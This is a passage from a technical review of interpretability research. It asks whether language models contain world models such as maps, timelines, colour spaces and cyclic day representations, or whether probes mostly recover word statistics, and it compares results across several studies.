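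One of their tests measured whether pairs of colours that look alike also have similar activations. It needs no trained probe, since it only compares two tables of similarities. The score is Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. The language model BERT reached 0.26 at its best layer, so about 63% of comparisons came out in the same order in both tables, modestly above the 50% expected by chance. Static fastText embeddings reached 0.23, and the best of three tables of co-occurrence statistics reached 0.17.

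Their other test gave much higher scores. They fitted a linear map from activations to CIELAB coordinates and subtracted the score the same method got with the chips' colours shuffled. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA, a related model, scored 0.78. But the co-occurrence tables scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and fastText 0.72.

These high scores may come more from the survey than from the models. Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by an average of the vectors for the terms people had used for it, weighted by how many people had used each term. A chip that half the people called blue and half called green would be halfway between the vectors for *blue* and *green*, wherever those vectors were. Even 18 random vectors might do quite well on this test. Shuffling the colours would not expose the problem, because it also destroys the link between the colours and the names people gave them. The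 similarity test avoids this problem by comparing the terms themselves.

Abdou and colleagues also found that the match was worse for colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases such as *Red Army*, and better for those that describe many different things. One would expect this if the models learned the structure of colour from patterns of use, but a model that had learned about colours in a deeper sense would also have had to learn from those patterns.

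Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 with prompts instead of decoding their activations. They gave the model about twenty worked examples and asked it to continue. An example might be a small grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top right-hand corner, labelled "northeast". For colours, they paired the red, green and blue values of a shade with its name. They then tested the models on words missing from the examples, such as *south* and *west* after examples of *north* and *east*.

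A model could have memorised such pairs from web pages, so they also rotated the worlds. If the examples call east "north", someone who understands the relations between directions should call west "south". In a third version they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations. Here are the shares of first answers that the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, got right:

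| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms (*left*, *top*) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Rotation made almost no difference, so simple memorisation does not explain the results. GPT-3 was still wrong most of the time, even though the scoring was generous enough to count "red" as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red". The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing on directions and spatial terms. The experiment shows that the relations influence GPT-3's answers, but not where in GPT-3 they are.

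### Days and months in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Unlike a line from Monday to Sunday, a circle puts Sunday next to Monday. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined the activations that each group could rebuild.

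In GPT-2, one group gave a circle of days in the right order, another a circle of months, and a third a circle of twentieth-century years. In Mistral 7B, a newer model, the researchers found circles of days and months. No one supplied the autoencoder with the order of the days, so the order did not come from a probe's labels, as it could have with the maps. However, the researchers had to pick out the circles from 1,000 groups. They also devised two statistical measures of whether a two-dimensional pattern is more than a combination of simpler ones. When they combined these measures, the three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

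To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. A network's activations can therefore represent weekdays and months in order even if the network can't calculate with them.

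For the two newer models, they then changed the day inside the network. They trained a probe to place day α at the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

on a circle, moved the activation to the point for another day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. For these problems, then, the causal evidence is better than it is for the maps. Still, swapping one day's point for another's would work with seven points in any arrangement, as long as the network used the plane to tell which day it was. The swaps alone do not show that the circular order matters.

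Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found the same shifts. But stating a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

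Gupta and colleagues also moved an early-layer activation steadily around the circle. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Part of this pattern comes from the outputs for the names of the days, and weekdays already have seven distinct values, so the result may not carry over to colours or places. Still, they have a good case that the model represents the week as seven labels in the right order rather than as passing time. They also mention work by Feucht and others in which a model arranges cyclic concepts in a circle but doesn't use the circle for the calculation.

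### Newer studies

Later work has mostly extended these methods rather than repeating the original measurements on larger models. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reused Llama-2-7b and Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a probe that also searches for curved functions of date and position that the activations predict. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a linear regression to the years 1990 to 2024 in five languages, including Arabic and Hausa, to test whether the years lie along a line.

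Two studies come closer to testing whether a model can build a map. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports a high R² and small errors for a probe that recovers the coordinates of places from their names. The probe is nonlinear, so it may compute more of the answer itself than a linear probe would. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, decoded the positions of objects in synthetic scenes and intervened to test whether the models use them. Because the scenes are synthetic, a model cannot have learned the objects' positions from its training text, the way it could have learned where Paris is.

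Language models still seem to be weak at detailed maps of cities. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models coordinates in Los Angeles and London and compared the models' descriptions with Airbnb listings. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than descriptions drawn at random from other listings, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. This is not a direct test of a map, because a model might know where a street is and still fail to describe a pair of coordinates. The researchers did find spatially organised activations, but in models they had first trained on locations.

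Researchers outside the companies usually cannot probe the largest commercial models because they have no access to the activations. Feuerstein and colleagues worked with output vectors instead. As a control, they drew the time axis between randomly chosen texts, ignoring their dates. If the vectors contain a direction for time, an axis drawn this way should not put other texts in chronological order.

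The table below lists the main results. Its scores measure different things, so an R² of 0.91 for a map cannot be compared directly with a τ of 0.26 for colours.

| Structure | Model | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of places | Llama-2-70b | Linear probe | R² 0.91 (world), 0.86 (US), 0.36 (New York) |
| Dates | Llama-2-70b | Linear probe | R² 0.84 (deaths), 0.89 (works), 0.75 (headlines) |
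| Similarity of colours | BERT | Comparison of similarity tables | τ up to 0.26 |
| Colour coordinates | BERT | Linear map, minus shuffled control | 0.76 |
| Compass directions | GPT-3 | Prompting with examples of other directions | 30% correct, 29% in rotated worlds |
| Circle of days | Mistral 7B | Sparse autoencoder, then intervention | 31 of 49 weekday problems solved |
| Circle of months | Mistral 7B | Sparse autoencoder, then intervention | 125 of 144 month problems solved |
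| Circles of days and months | GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 8 of 49 and 10 of 144 problems solved |

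## Do the structures belong to one representation?

The argument from many structures depends on the map, the timeline and the other structures being in one representation. They might share only a *layer*, so that probes find all of them in the same list of numbers. They might also share *directions* within that layer, so that one weighted sum of the numbers gives information about several structures. Or they might belong to one *state* that several of the network's computations use, as a navigator uses one chart both to measure distances and to set a course. Only a shared state would look much like a single world model. Gurnee and Tegmark's map and timeline are known to share a layer.

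### Sharing a layer

Finding two structures in one layer is weak evidence of any connection between them. If we train one network only on geography and another only on history, then join their activations into a single list, probes will recover both a map and a timeline from that list, although the two networks are unrelated. Within one network, the later layers get most of their information about a name through the activations in the middle layers, so a network with both a map and a timeline will probably have both there, whether or not they are connected.

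There is also plenty of room. Suppose that the activation for a name is

$$a = p\,u + t\,v + \text{rest} ,$$

where *p* is a latitude, *t* is a date (both scaled to similar ranges), and *u* and *v* are directions of length 1. A probe that measures the activation along *u* gets

$$u \cdot a = p + t\,(u \cdot v) + u \cdot \text{rest} .$$

If *u* and *v* are at right angles, $u \cdot v$ is zero and the date does not disturb the latitude. A space of 8,192 dimensions has room for 8,192 directions at right angles to one another, and a map and a timeline need only three. If small disturbances don't matter, there is room for far more. For two random directions in this space, $u \cdot v$ is typically about 0.01, so they are within a degree of a right angle. A standard probability bound shows that the space has room for more than 700 million directions with every pair within six degrees of a right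 angle. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called *superposition*, and Gurnee and Tegmark generally expect networks to store features like this.

### What a probe can fit by itself

A layer can even appear to contain structures that nobody would credit to the network. Hewitt and Liang demonstrated this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from its activation. For comparison, they created a *control task* by giving each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no basis in language, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

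| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo represents an arbitrary labelling of the English vocabulary. The linear probe did much worse on the random tags, though its 71% accuracy still took a lot of memorising. On another task, which was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, one nonlinear probe did slightly better on the control than on the real task.

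Other researchers have criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one tag per word removes the ambiguity of real language and can make the control task rather trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of two ELMo layers also suggests this. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual words are harder to identify from the second layer. Selectivity is still used as a baseline, for example in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and it works best for comparing different probes on the same activations.

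The control does not apply directly to the map, because Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on names not used in training, and no probe could predict a random position for a new name. A suitable control would move each country, with its towns, to a random place on the globe and retrain the probe. If the probe did nearly as well on this scrambled map, most of its success on the real map could come from country markers.

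### Sharing directions

A network should use separate directions for subjects as different as geography and chronology. If latitude and date of death both increased along a single direction, a medieval Norwegian and a modern Sicilian could end up at the same point on it. Gurnee and Tegmark couldn't have found a connection between the two subjects anyway, because they trained a separate probe for each of their six datasets, and no dataset had both places and dates.

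Shared directions make more sense within a single structure. In Tehenan and colleagues' models, for example, *above* and *below* are opposite directions on one axis, and *left* is roughly at right angles to *above*. In the map, a shared direction would mean that cities and lakes have the same latitude direction. But a network might have one direction for the latitudes of cities and another for those of natural landmarks, and a probe trained on both could add the two together.

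Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one type of thing out of the probe's training data and then trying the probe on it. The table gives the average proximity error for Llama-2-70b, where 0.5 is what random predictions would score:

| Dataset | Type included in training | Type left out |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.266 | 0.322 |
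| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| News headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The probes mostly carried over to the type left out of training, with no loss for historical figures. Songs, films and books were the main exception, but the order of their predicted dates stayed largely correct, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the probe shifted a whole type too early or too late. They left out only types that made up a minority of a dataset, so they never tested a world-map probe on towns after training it on everything else.

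These results make it unlikely that the network has an unconnected map for each type of place. The directions along which the activations vary most do tend to separate the types, but this is compatible with a shared map, since cities and lakes can form distinct clusters and still have north in the same direction. However, unity within the map leaves open how the map is related to the timeline. It also doesn't favour a world model over word associations, since a Finnish town and a Finnish lake presumably occur with many of the same words.

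### Testing a place and a date together

A direct test would use things that have both a place and a date, such as battles. Researchers could train a place probe on towns and a date probe on people, as before, and apply both to the activations for battle names. If both probes worked, the activation for a single name would contain both a place and a date, along the directions learned from towns and people.

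That would still show only that the activation contains both a place and a date. To find out whether any computation combines them, researchers could change only the date in the activation and ask a question that depends on both. Waterloo was in the Kingdom of the Netherlands in 1815 and in Belgium by 1900. If the network combines place and date, changing the battle's date to 1900 should change its answer about which state the battlefield was in, but not its answer about the nearest large city. Many battles are named after places, so a place probe could succeed on "the Battle of Waterloo" without any information about the battle. Events whose names don't include a place, like the Gunpowder Plot, would make a stricter test.

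Nobody seems to have published such a test on a language model. The nearest work is on models that process images or video as well as text. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed pictures of objects at 16 positions on a grid and recorded the activation for the object's name in a question about the image. They subtracted the object's average activation to get a vector for each position. Adding these vectors to activations reversed a median of about 64% of left-or-right answers across 11 models, compared with about 30% for random vectors of the same length. They found similar vectors for time in video models, and in a minimal test the axes for space and time were well separated. However, "space" here means a position in the picture and "time" means a moment in the clip, which are very different from the latitude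 of a town and the century of a battle.

### Sharing a state

Some evidence suggests that language models lack a common state even for space alone. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered spatial variables from intermediate layers, with an R² of up to about 0.4, but the representations were fragmented and differed between tasks. The maps in animal brains, by contrast, support several spatial computations at once.

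The best evidence that a network can share a state comes from board games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small networks on mixtures of two games, with 20 million move sequences from each. In the comparisons that follow, one game was always ordinary Othello, called Classic, and the other was one of three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the outermost two of the discs it traps. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Iago has the same rules as Classic, but its tokens stand for different squares.

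Chawla and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each game to recover the state of every square. They compared the probes' directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles:

| Compared with Classic | Similarity | After the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | up to 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
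| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

The last column should be read with some caution. Even random directions reached 0.68 after the best rotation, because a rotation in 512 dimensions can be adjusted in many ways.

Chawla and colleagues also intervened on the activations, because similar directions alone would not show that the network uses them in the same way. While a network was processing one game, they added a direction from the other game's probe, such as the one for "this square is mine", and checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. The other game's directions worked nearly as well as the current game's own, even for DelFlank. This is good evidence of a state that the network uses under more than one set of rules.

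Iago's directions, by contrast, have almost nothing in common with Classic's before rotation. When the researchers gave the network a Classic game and applied one fixed rotation at any of the first seven layers, it predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The network has learned the same structure for both games but seems to store it in two places.

The games do not fully share a representation where they conflict. Some sequences of moves are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The more often the two games disagreed about a square, the more the square's directions differed between them. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 helps determine which game's rules the network applies. On these ambiguous sequences, Classic's share of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games was 0.48. Steering the circuit toward Classic raised this share to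 0.68, and steering it the other way lowered it to 0.01. With Classic and DelFlank, long ambiguous sequences almost never occur in training, and on these the probe for DelFlank's board was only about 67% accurate, compared with 99% for Classic's.

Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and used a single architecture, so the details may not generalise. But their results suggest that networks share a state where two processes overlap. If so, the less two structures have in common, the less likely a network is to use one state for both. This is a difficulty for the argument from many structures, which relies on latitude and year of death being unrelated.

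### New cities that stay off the map

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) studied whether networks use one map for several tasks. Park trained small networks on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two line segments cross. The networks received only an arbitrary number for each city and the answers, never the coordinates.

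A network trained on one task arranged cities in a way specific to that task. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, and training on angles produced a curved surface. Training on two or three tasks made the networks' arrangements more alike, even between networks with no task in common. Their similarity score reached about 0.85 out of 1 in the middle layers. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a world map was visible along the directions of greatest variation, without any probe. No network learned line crossing when trained on it alone, but networks could learn it alongside any other task.

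To test whether the tasks share one map, as they appear to, Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. If all tasks used the same positions, learning the new cities through one task should have let the network use them in the others. Training on angles improved its performance on Atlantis in every task, but after training on distances it could use the new cities only for distances.

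Park calls distance a *divergent* task because networks trained on it alone had arrangements unlike those from other tasks. Further training on distance together with a second task usually gave worse results than further training on the better of the two alone. When Park applied a probe trained on the old cities to Atlantis, the probe's errors were nearly ten times as large if distance had been among the tasks. A network trained with Atlantis from the beginning placed it as accurately as other cities, so the city's location does not explain the errors.

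Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in "hidden spaces" that probes don't reveal, but he calls his findings correlational. They come from small networks and concern how training changes a representation, so the original seven-task network may still use one map for its answers. But a clean map in the activations doesn't guarantee that new information will reach every task through it. The experiments covered only geography, and every task was computed from the same coordinates.

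### When training should recover the hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) prove in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* that training on many tasks can recover the variables behind the data. In their setting, the world consists of *d* hidden variables *z*, each −1 or 1, and every combination can occur. The network receives data $x = \psi(z)$, where ψ may be complicated but must be invertible, so the data determine the hidden variables.

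They measure complexity by *degree*. Any function of such variables can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product. Thus $z_1 + z_2$ has degree 1 and $z_1 z_2$ has degree 2. For a function with several outputs, the degrees add up. The network first computes a representation Φ from the data and then a function $g_i$ for each task $h_i$. The theorem assumes that training finds the solution with the smallest total degree,

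$$\deg(\Phi) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \deg(g_i) , \qquad \text{with } g_i(\Phi(x)) = h_i(x) \text{ for every task.}$$

A small example shows why the number of tasks matters. Let the data be $x_1 = z_1$ and $x_2 = z_1 z_2$, so that $z_2 = x_1 x_2$, and let each task be to compute a different multiple of $z_2$. Solving each task directly from the data has complexity 2, so *n* tasks have a total complexity of 2*n*. Recovering both hidden variables first has complexity 1 + 2 = 3, and each task then adds 1, for a total of *n* + 3. The direct route is simpler for one task, but recovering the hidden variables is simpler for more than three, because all the tasks share that first step.

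Having many tasks is not enough. Zhang and colleagues show that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps all the information is equally good on average, however scrambled it is. Their main theorem therefore assumes that tasks are drawn in two steps, which slightly favours simple tasks. First a maximum degree *k* is drawn from 1 to *d*, where each value has some positive probability, and then a random task of degree at most *k* in the hidden variables. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the best representation then recovers every hidden variable exactly, except that their order may change and some signs may flip.

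These assumptions are strong. The theorem concerns the ideal solution, and nobody knows how close ordinary training comes to it. The proof requires some tasks in which a hidden variable is itself the answer, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this requirement can often be dropped. The result can also fail if the network's architecture needs a lot of computation to produce simple functions of the hidden variables. And text doesn't completely determine the state of the world.

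By the theorem, if latitude and date were among the hidden variables, each would have its own coordinate in a representation that all tasks could use. This is some reason to expect a good world model to contain both a map and a timeline, even if no single task needs both. But the representation would recover whatever variables generated the data, and for text these could include topics and regional vocabularies as well as places and dates.

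## How much of this can simple word statistics recover?

Regional vocabulary alone is enough to draw a rough map. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) drew one from American newspapers in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*. They expected that "cities that are located together are debated together", and that the names of neighbouring cities would therefore appear in similar paragraphs.

To test this, they took samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers of the mid-1990s. They counted which words occurred in which paragraphs and compressed the table of counts to 300 numbers per word. They then measured how similar the names of 50 large American cities were to one another. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, used these similarities, and no geographic coordinates, to place the cities on a flat sheet with similar ones close together. The result correlated with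 the real map at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities from memory, the average of their maps correlated with the real map at 0.56.

Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which might explain the result. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion words of other text, counting only how often two city names occurred within a few words of each other. The correlation was 0.32. These maps are crude, and the method cannot distinguish a map from its mirror image because it recovers only the distances between cities, not their compass directions. Still, *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022), which builds on this experiment, concludes that a geographical map does not strictly require any spatial computation.

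### Hundreds of attributes from one vector

A trained probe gets much more out of word statistics. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) took word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities, computed from 100 billion words of news. They fitted logistic regressions to predict facts recorded in the FreeBase database from these vectors, and tested them on countries and cities left out of the fit. The distances between the predicted positions of cities had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances, compared with 0.45 for the plain similarity between their vectors. For countries, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.36. Some of the errors look cultural. The regressions put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius, and moved Central American countries towards South America.

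Location was only one of many attributes predicted from the same vectors. For countries, there were 707 numerical attributes and 247 yes-or-no ones. The table gives some of the numerical results. Each score is the typical error in a country's rank, as a share of the number of countries, so lower is better.

| Attribute | Regression on word vectors | Always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
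| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Fertility rate | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Numeric ISO code | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Gupta, Boleda and colleagues call an attribute "contextually supported" if the contexts in which a name appears indicate the attribute's value. Calling codes follow geography, though they look arbitrary; those that begin with 2, for instance, are African. ISO codes are roughly alphabetical, so the way people write about a country doesn't reflect its code, and the regression did worse on them than guessing the mean. People write about Luxembourg as rich and India as poor, which helps predict GDP per person but is much less help with total GDP.

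Researchers can already decode a map and much else from one static vector per country, so the number of structures they can decode from a representation is poor evidence that a network has learned more than word associations. That number may mostly reflect how many subjects people write about.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared word2vec with five language models: BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes each, and GPT-2. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities. With a nonlinear probe, the average error was 2,612 km for word2vec and between 3,315 and 4,613 km for the language models. With a linear probe, the larger BERT did slightly better than word2vec (3,077 km against 3,447 km), and the other four did worse. These errors are all very large, but probes trained on shuffled coordinates were off by about 7,000 to 8,000 km.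 Within the BERT and RoBERTa families, the larger model was always more accurate, so the results left open whether a much larger one would do better than static vectors like word2vec's.

Barenholtz says that Gurnee and Tegmark criticised the earlier comparison as limited to small models and a few hundred cities. The models were small, but the comparison covered more than ten times that many cities. Gurnee and Tegmark also did not test static embeddings on their own data, which would have shown how much of their map and timeline could be recovered from word associations.

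### Three levels of comparison

Barenholtz has made that comparison. He took Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, kept their split into training and test items, and applied the same kind of linear probe to three kinds of representation.

The simplest level is the *averaged word vector* of a name, which is the same for every place called Springfield. Next come *entity vectors* from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. It fits each vector to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. Each Springfield therefore has its own vector, though that vector doesn't change with context. For the third level, Barenholtz used activations from Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, which are both *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models.

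On all the names they covered, averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78, close to the 0.88 and 0.79 that Gurnee and Tegmark published for it. Word averages recover a substantial part of the map and the timeline, but the language model does much better. The first version of the study reported higher figures for static vectors. MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement by Barenholtz's laboratory, gives 0.71 to 0.87 for city coordinates and birth years. The revised version drops an analysis of 272 cities and reports the lower figures.

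To see what a probe on word averages might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors get closer to those of place names as the places get farther east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, western ones to American universities such as Purdue, and southern ones to *dengue* and *Madagascar*. Closeness to a single word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of these words is a coordinate. No single set of words was essential. Removing the directions associated with country names from the vectors lowered R² by about 0.09, leaving most of the signal.

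Entity vectors exist for only 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, so the three levels can be compared fairly only on those items:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
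| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows come from the same text and training, so the improvement between them comes largely from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz concludes that static entity vectors close most of the remaining gap. They match Pythia on coordinates, and on year of death the difference from Llama-2 is too small to be reliable.

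For places, however, this conclusion depends on using R². Replacing averaged words with entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec closes about 60% of the gap to Llama-2 in R², but only about 20% of the gap in median error. Pythia and the entity vectors have almost the same R², yet Pythia's typical error is half as large. This can happen because R² uses squared errors, so one place that is 10,000 km off counts as much as a hundred places that are each 1,000 km off. Pythia presumably places most locations roughly correctly and a few on the wrong continent, perhaps because some places share a name. The entity vectors avoid such large errors but are moderately wrong almost everywhere.

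### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz next asked what the language models' extra accuracy consists of. For comparison, he used an *oracle*, which is given each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's places in the training data. It puts Marseille and Lille at the same point, yet its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For historical figures, an oracle that is given the century of death has an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Country or century markers alone are therefore enough to produce an excellent R².

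To measure order *within* groups, he subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, and correlated what was left. The oracle scores zero on this test. The other results, on all the items that GloVe covers, were:

| Representation | Within continents (lat. / long.) | Within countries (lat. / long.) | Within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
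| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |

Barenholtz infers that the language models' advantage comes mostly from getting the country or century right. Richer word associations should improve this, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people of one century share events and vocabulary. A map or timeline should also arrange the places within a country or the people within a century.

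For dates, this inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose that the network has a true timeline, but one so blurred that the probe's predictions carry random errors of the same typical size in every century. If σ is the standard deviation of all the death years and *w* is their standard deviation within a century, the expected correlation within centuries is

$$r = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + \sigma^2\,(1-R^2)/R^2}} .$$

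Years spread evenly over a century have a *w* of about 29, and σ is about 450 for these people. Llama-2's R² of 0.78 gives an expected correlation of 0.12, Pythia's 0.70 gives 0.10, and GloVe's 0.50 gives 0.06. These are almost exactly the values Barenholtz measured. Any timeline with this overall accuracy would order people within a century about this badly, so the test cannot distinguish a blurred timeline from a set of century labels.

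The same calculation supports him on places. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% in longitude lies within countries. A map with Llama-2's R² and evenly spread errors should still show within-country correlations of about 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude. The measured correlations are 0.35 and 0.23, so Llama-2's probe does seem to be better at locating countries than at locating places within them.

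The poor ordering of places within countries is partly due to the probe, though. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function of a place's country could predict. The R² for the world map fell to almost nothing, as expected. But a new probe, trained on what was left, scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude at ordering places within their countries, well above the original probe's 0.35 and 0.23. A probe for the whole world can reduce its error most by getting countries right, so it can miss finer geography that the activations contain.

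Averaged word vectors also fail to predict much of this finer geography. When Barenholtz removed whatever those vectors could predict as well, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. These results are probably the study's strongest evidence that Llama-2 has a map, but they are not decisive, since the better entity vectors might have accounted for more. For dates, the correlation within centuries was only 0.13 to begin with, and it fell to 0.03.

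### Whole continents and periods left out

Barenholtz also set a harder test than Gurnee and Tegmark, who had left out single countries. He left out each of five continents in turn, and for the historical figures each of five periods with equal numbers of deaths. R² over all the predictions for missing groups was:

| Representation | Continent left out (lat. / long.) | Period left out |
|---|---|---|
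| GloVe | −0.52 / −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 / −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | −0.03 / −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 / −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 / −0.64 | 0.19 |

On continents left out of the probe's training data, every representation did worse than guessing the mean. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median error there was more than 150 degrees of longitude. If Llama-2's activations contained a map that a linear probe could extend from four continents to the fifth, this test should have detected it.

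But a network with a map could still fail this test. A probe trained without American places has to predict longitudes far outside the range of its training data. The map may also be curved. Karkada and colleagues find that language models represent geographic maps as curved sheets, and a flat approximation fitted to one part of a curved sheet can be badly wrong about another. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against a world map, though it does remove a possible argument for one.

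With missing periods, the two language models did better than predicting the mean, which no static vector managed. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, against 183 for GloVe. Llama-2's result is still not impressive, because dating every death to 1600 would give a median error of about 107 years if the deaths were spread evenly over that period.

### Pain and emotion

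Barenholtz ran the same comparison on two claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported that the activations of 25 language models separate sentences about pain from matched sentences about fear, sadness and other things. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence ranks higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, and averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88. The word vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71 at telling pain from intense positive experiences, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues reported that every language model separated the two.

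The other claim came from Sofroniew and colleagues, who decoded the emotions of fictional characters from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had told the model that wrote the stories never to name the emotion, so that a probe could not succeed merely by detecting the word. Their stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories that another researcher had generated with a different model from the same instructions. Averaged word vectors assigned 41% to 51% of these to the right one of twelve emotions, compared with 8% for a uniform guess. Avoiding the word *desperate* does not remove the words that usually appear with it. One of the original stories, for example, is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife.

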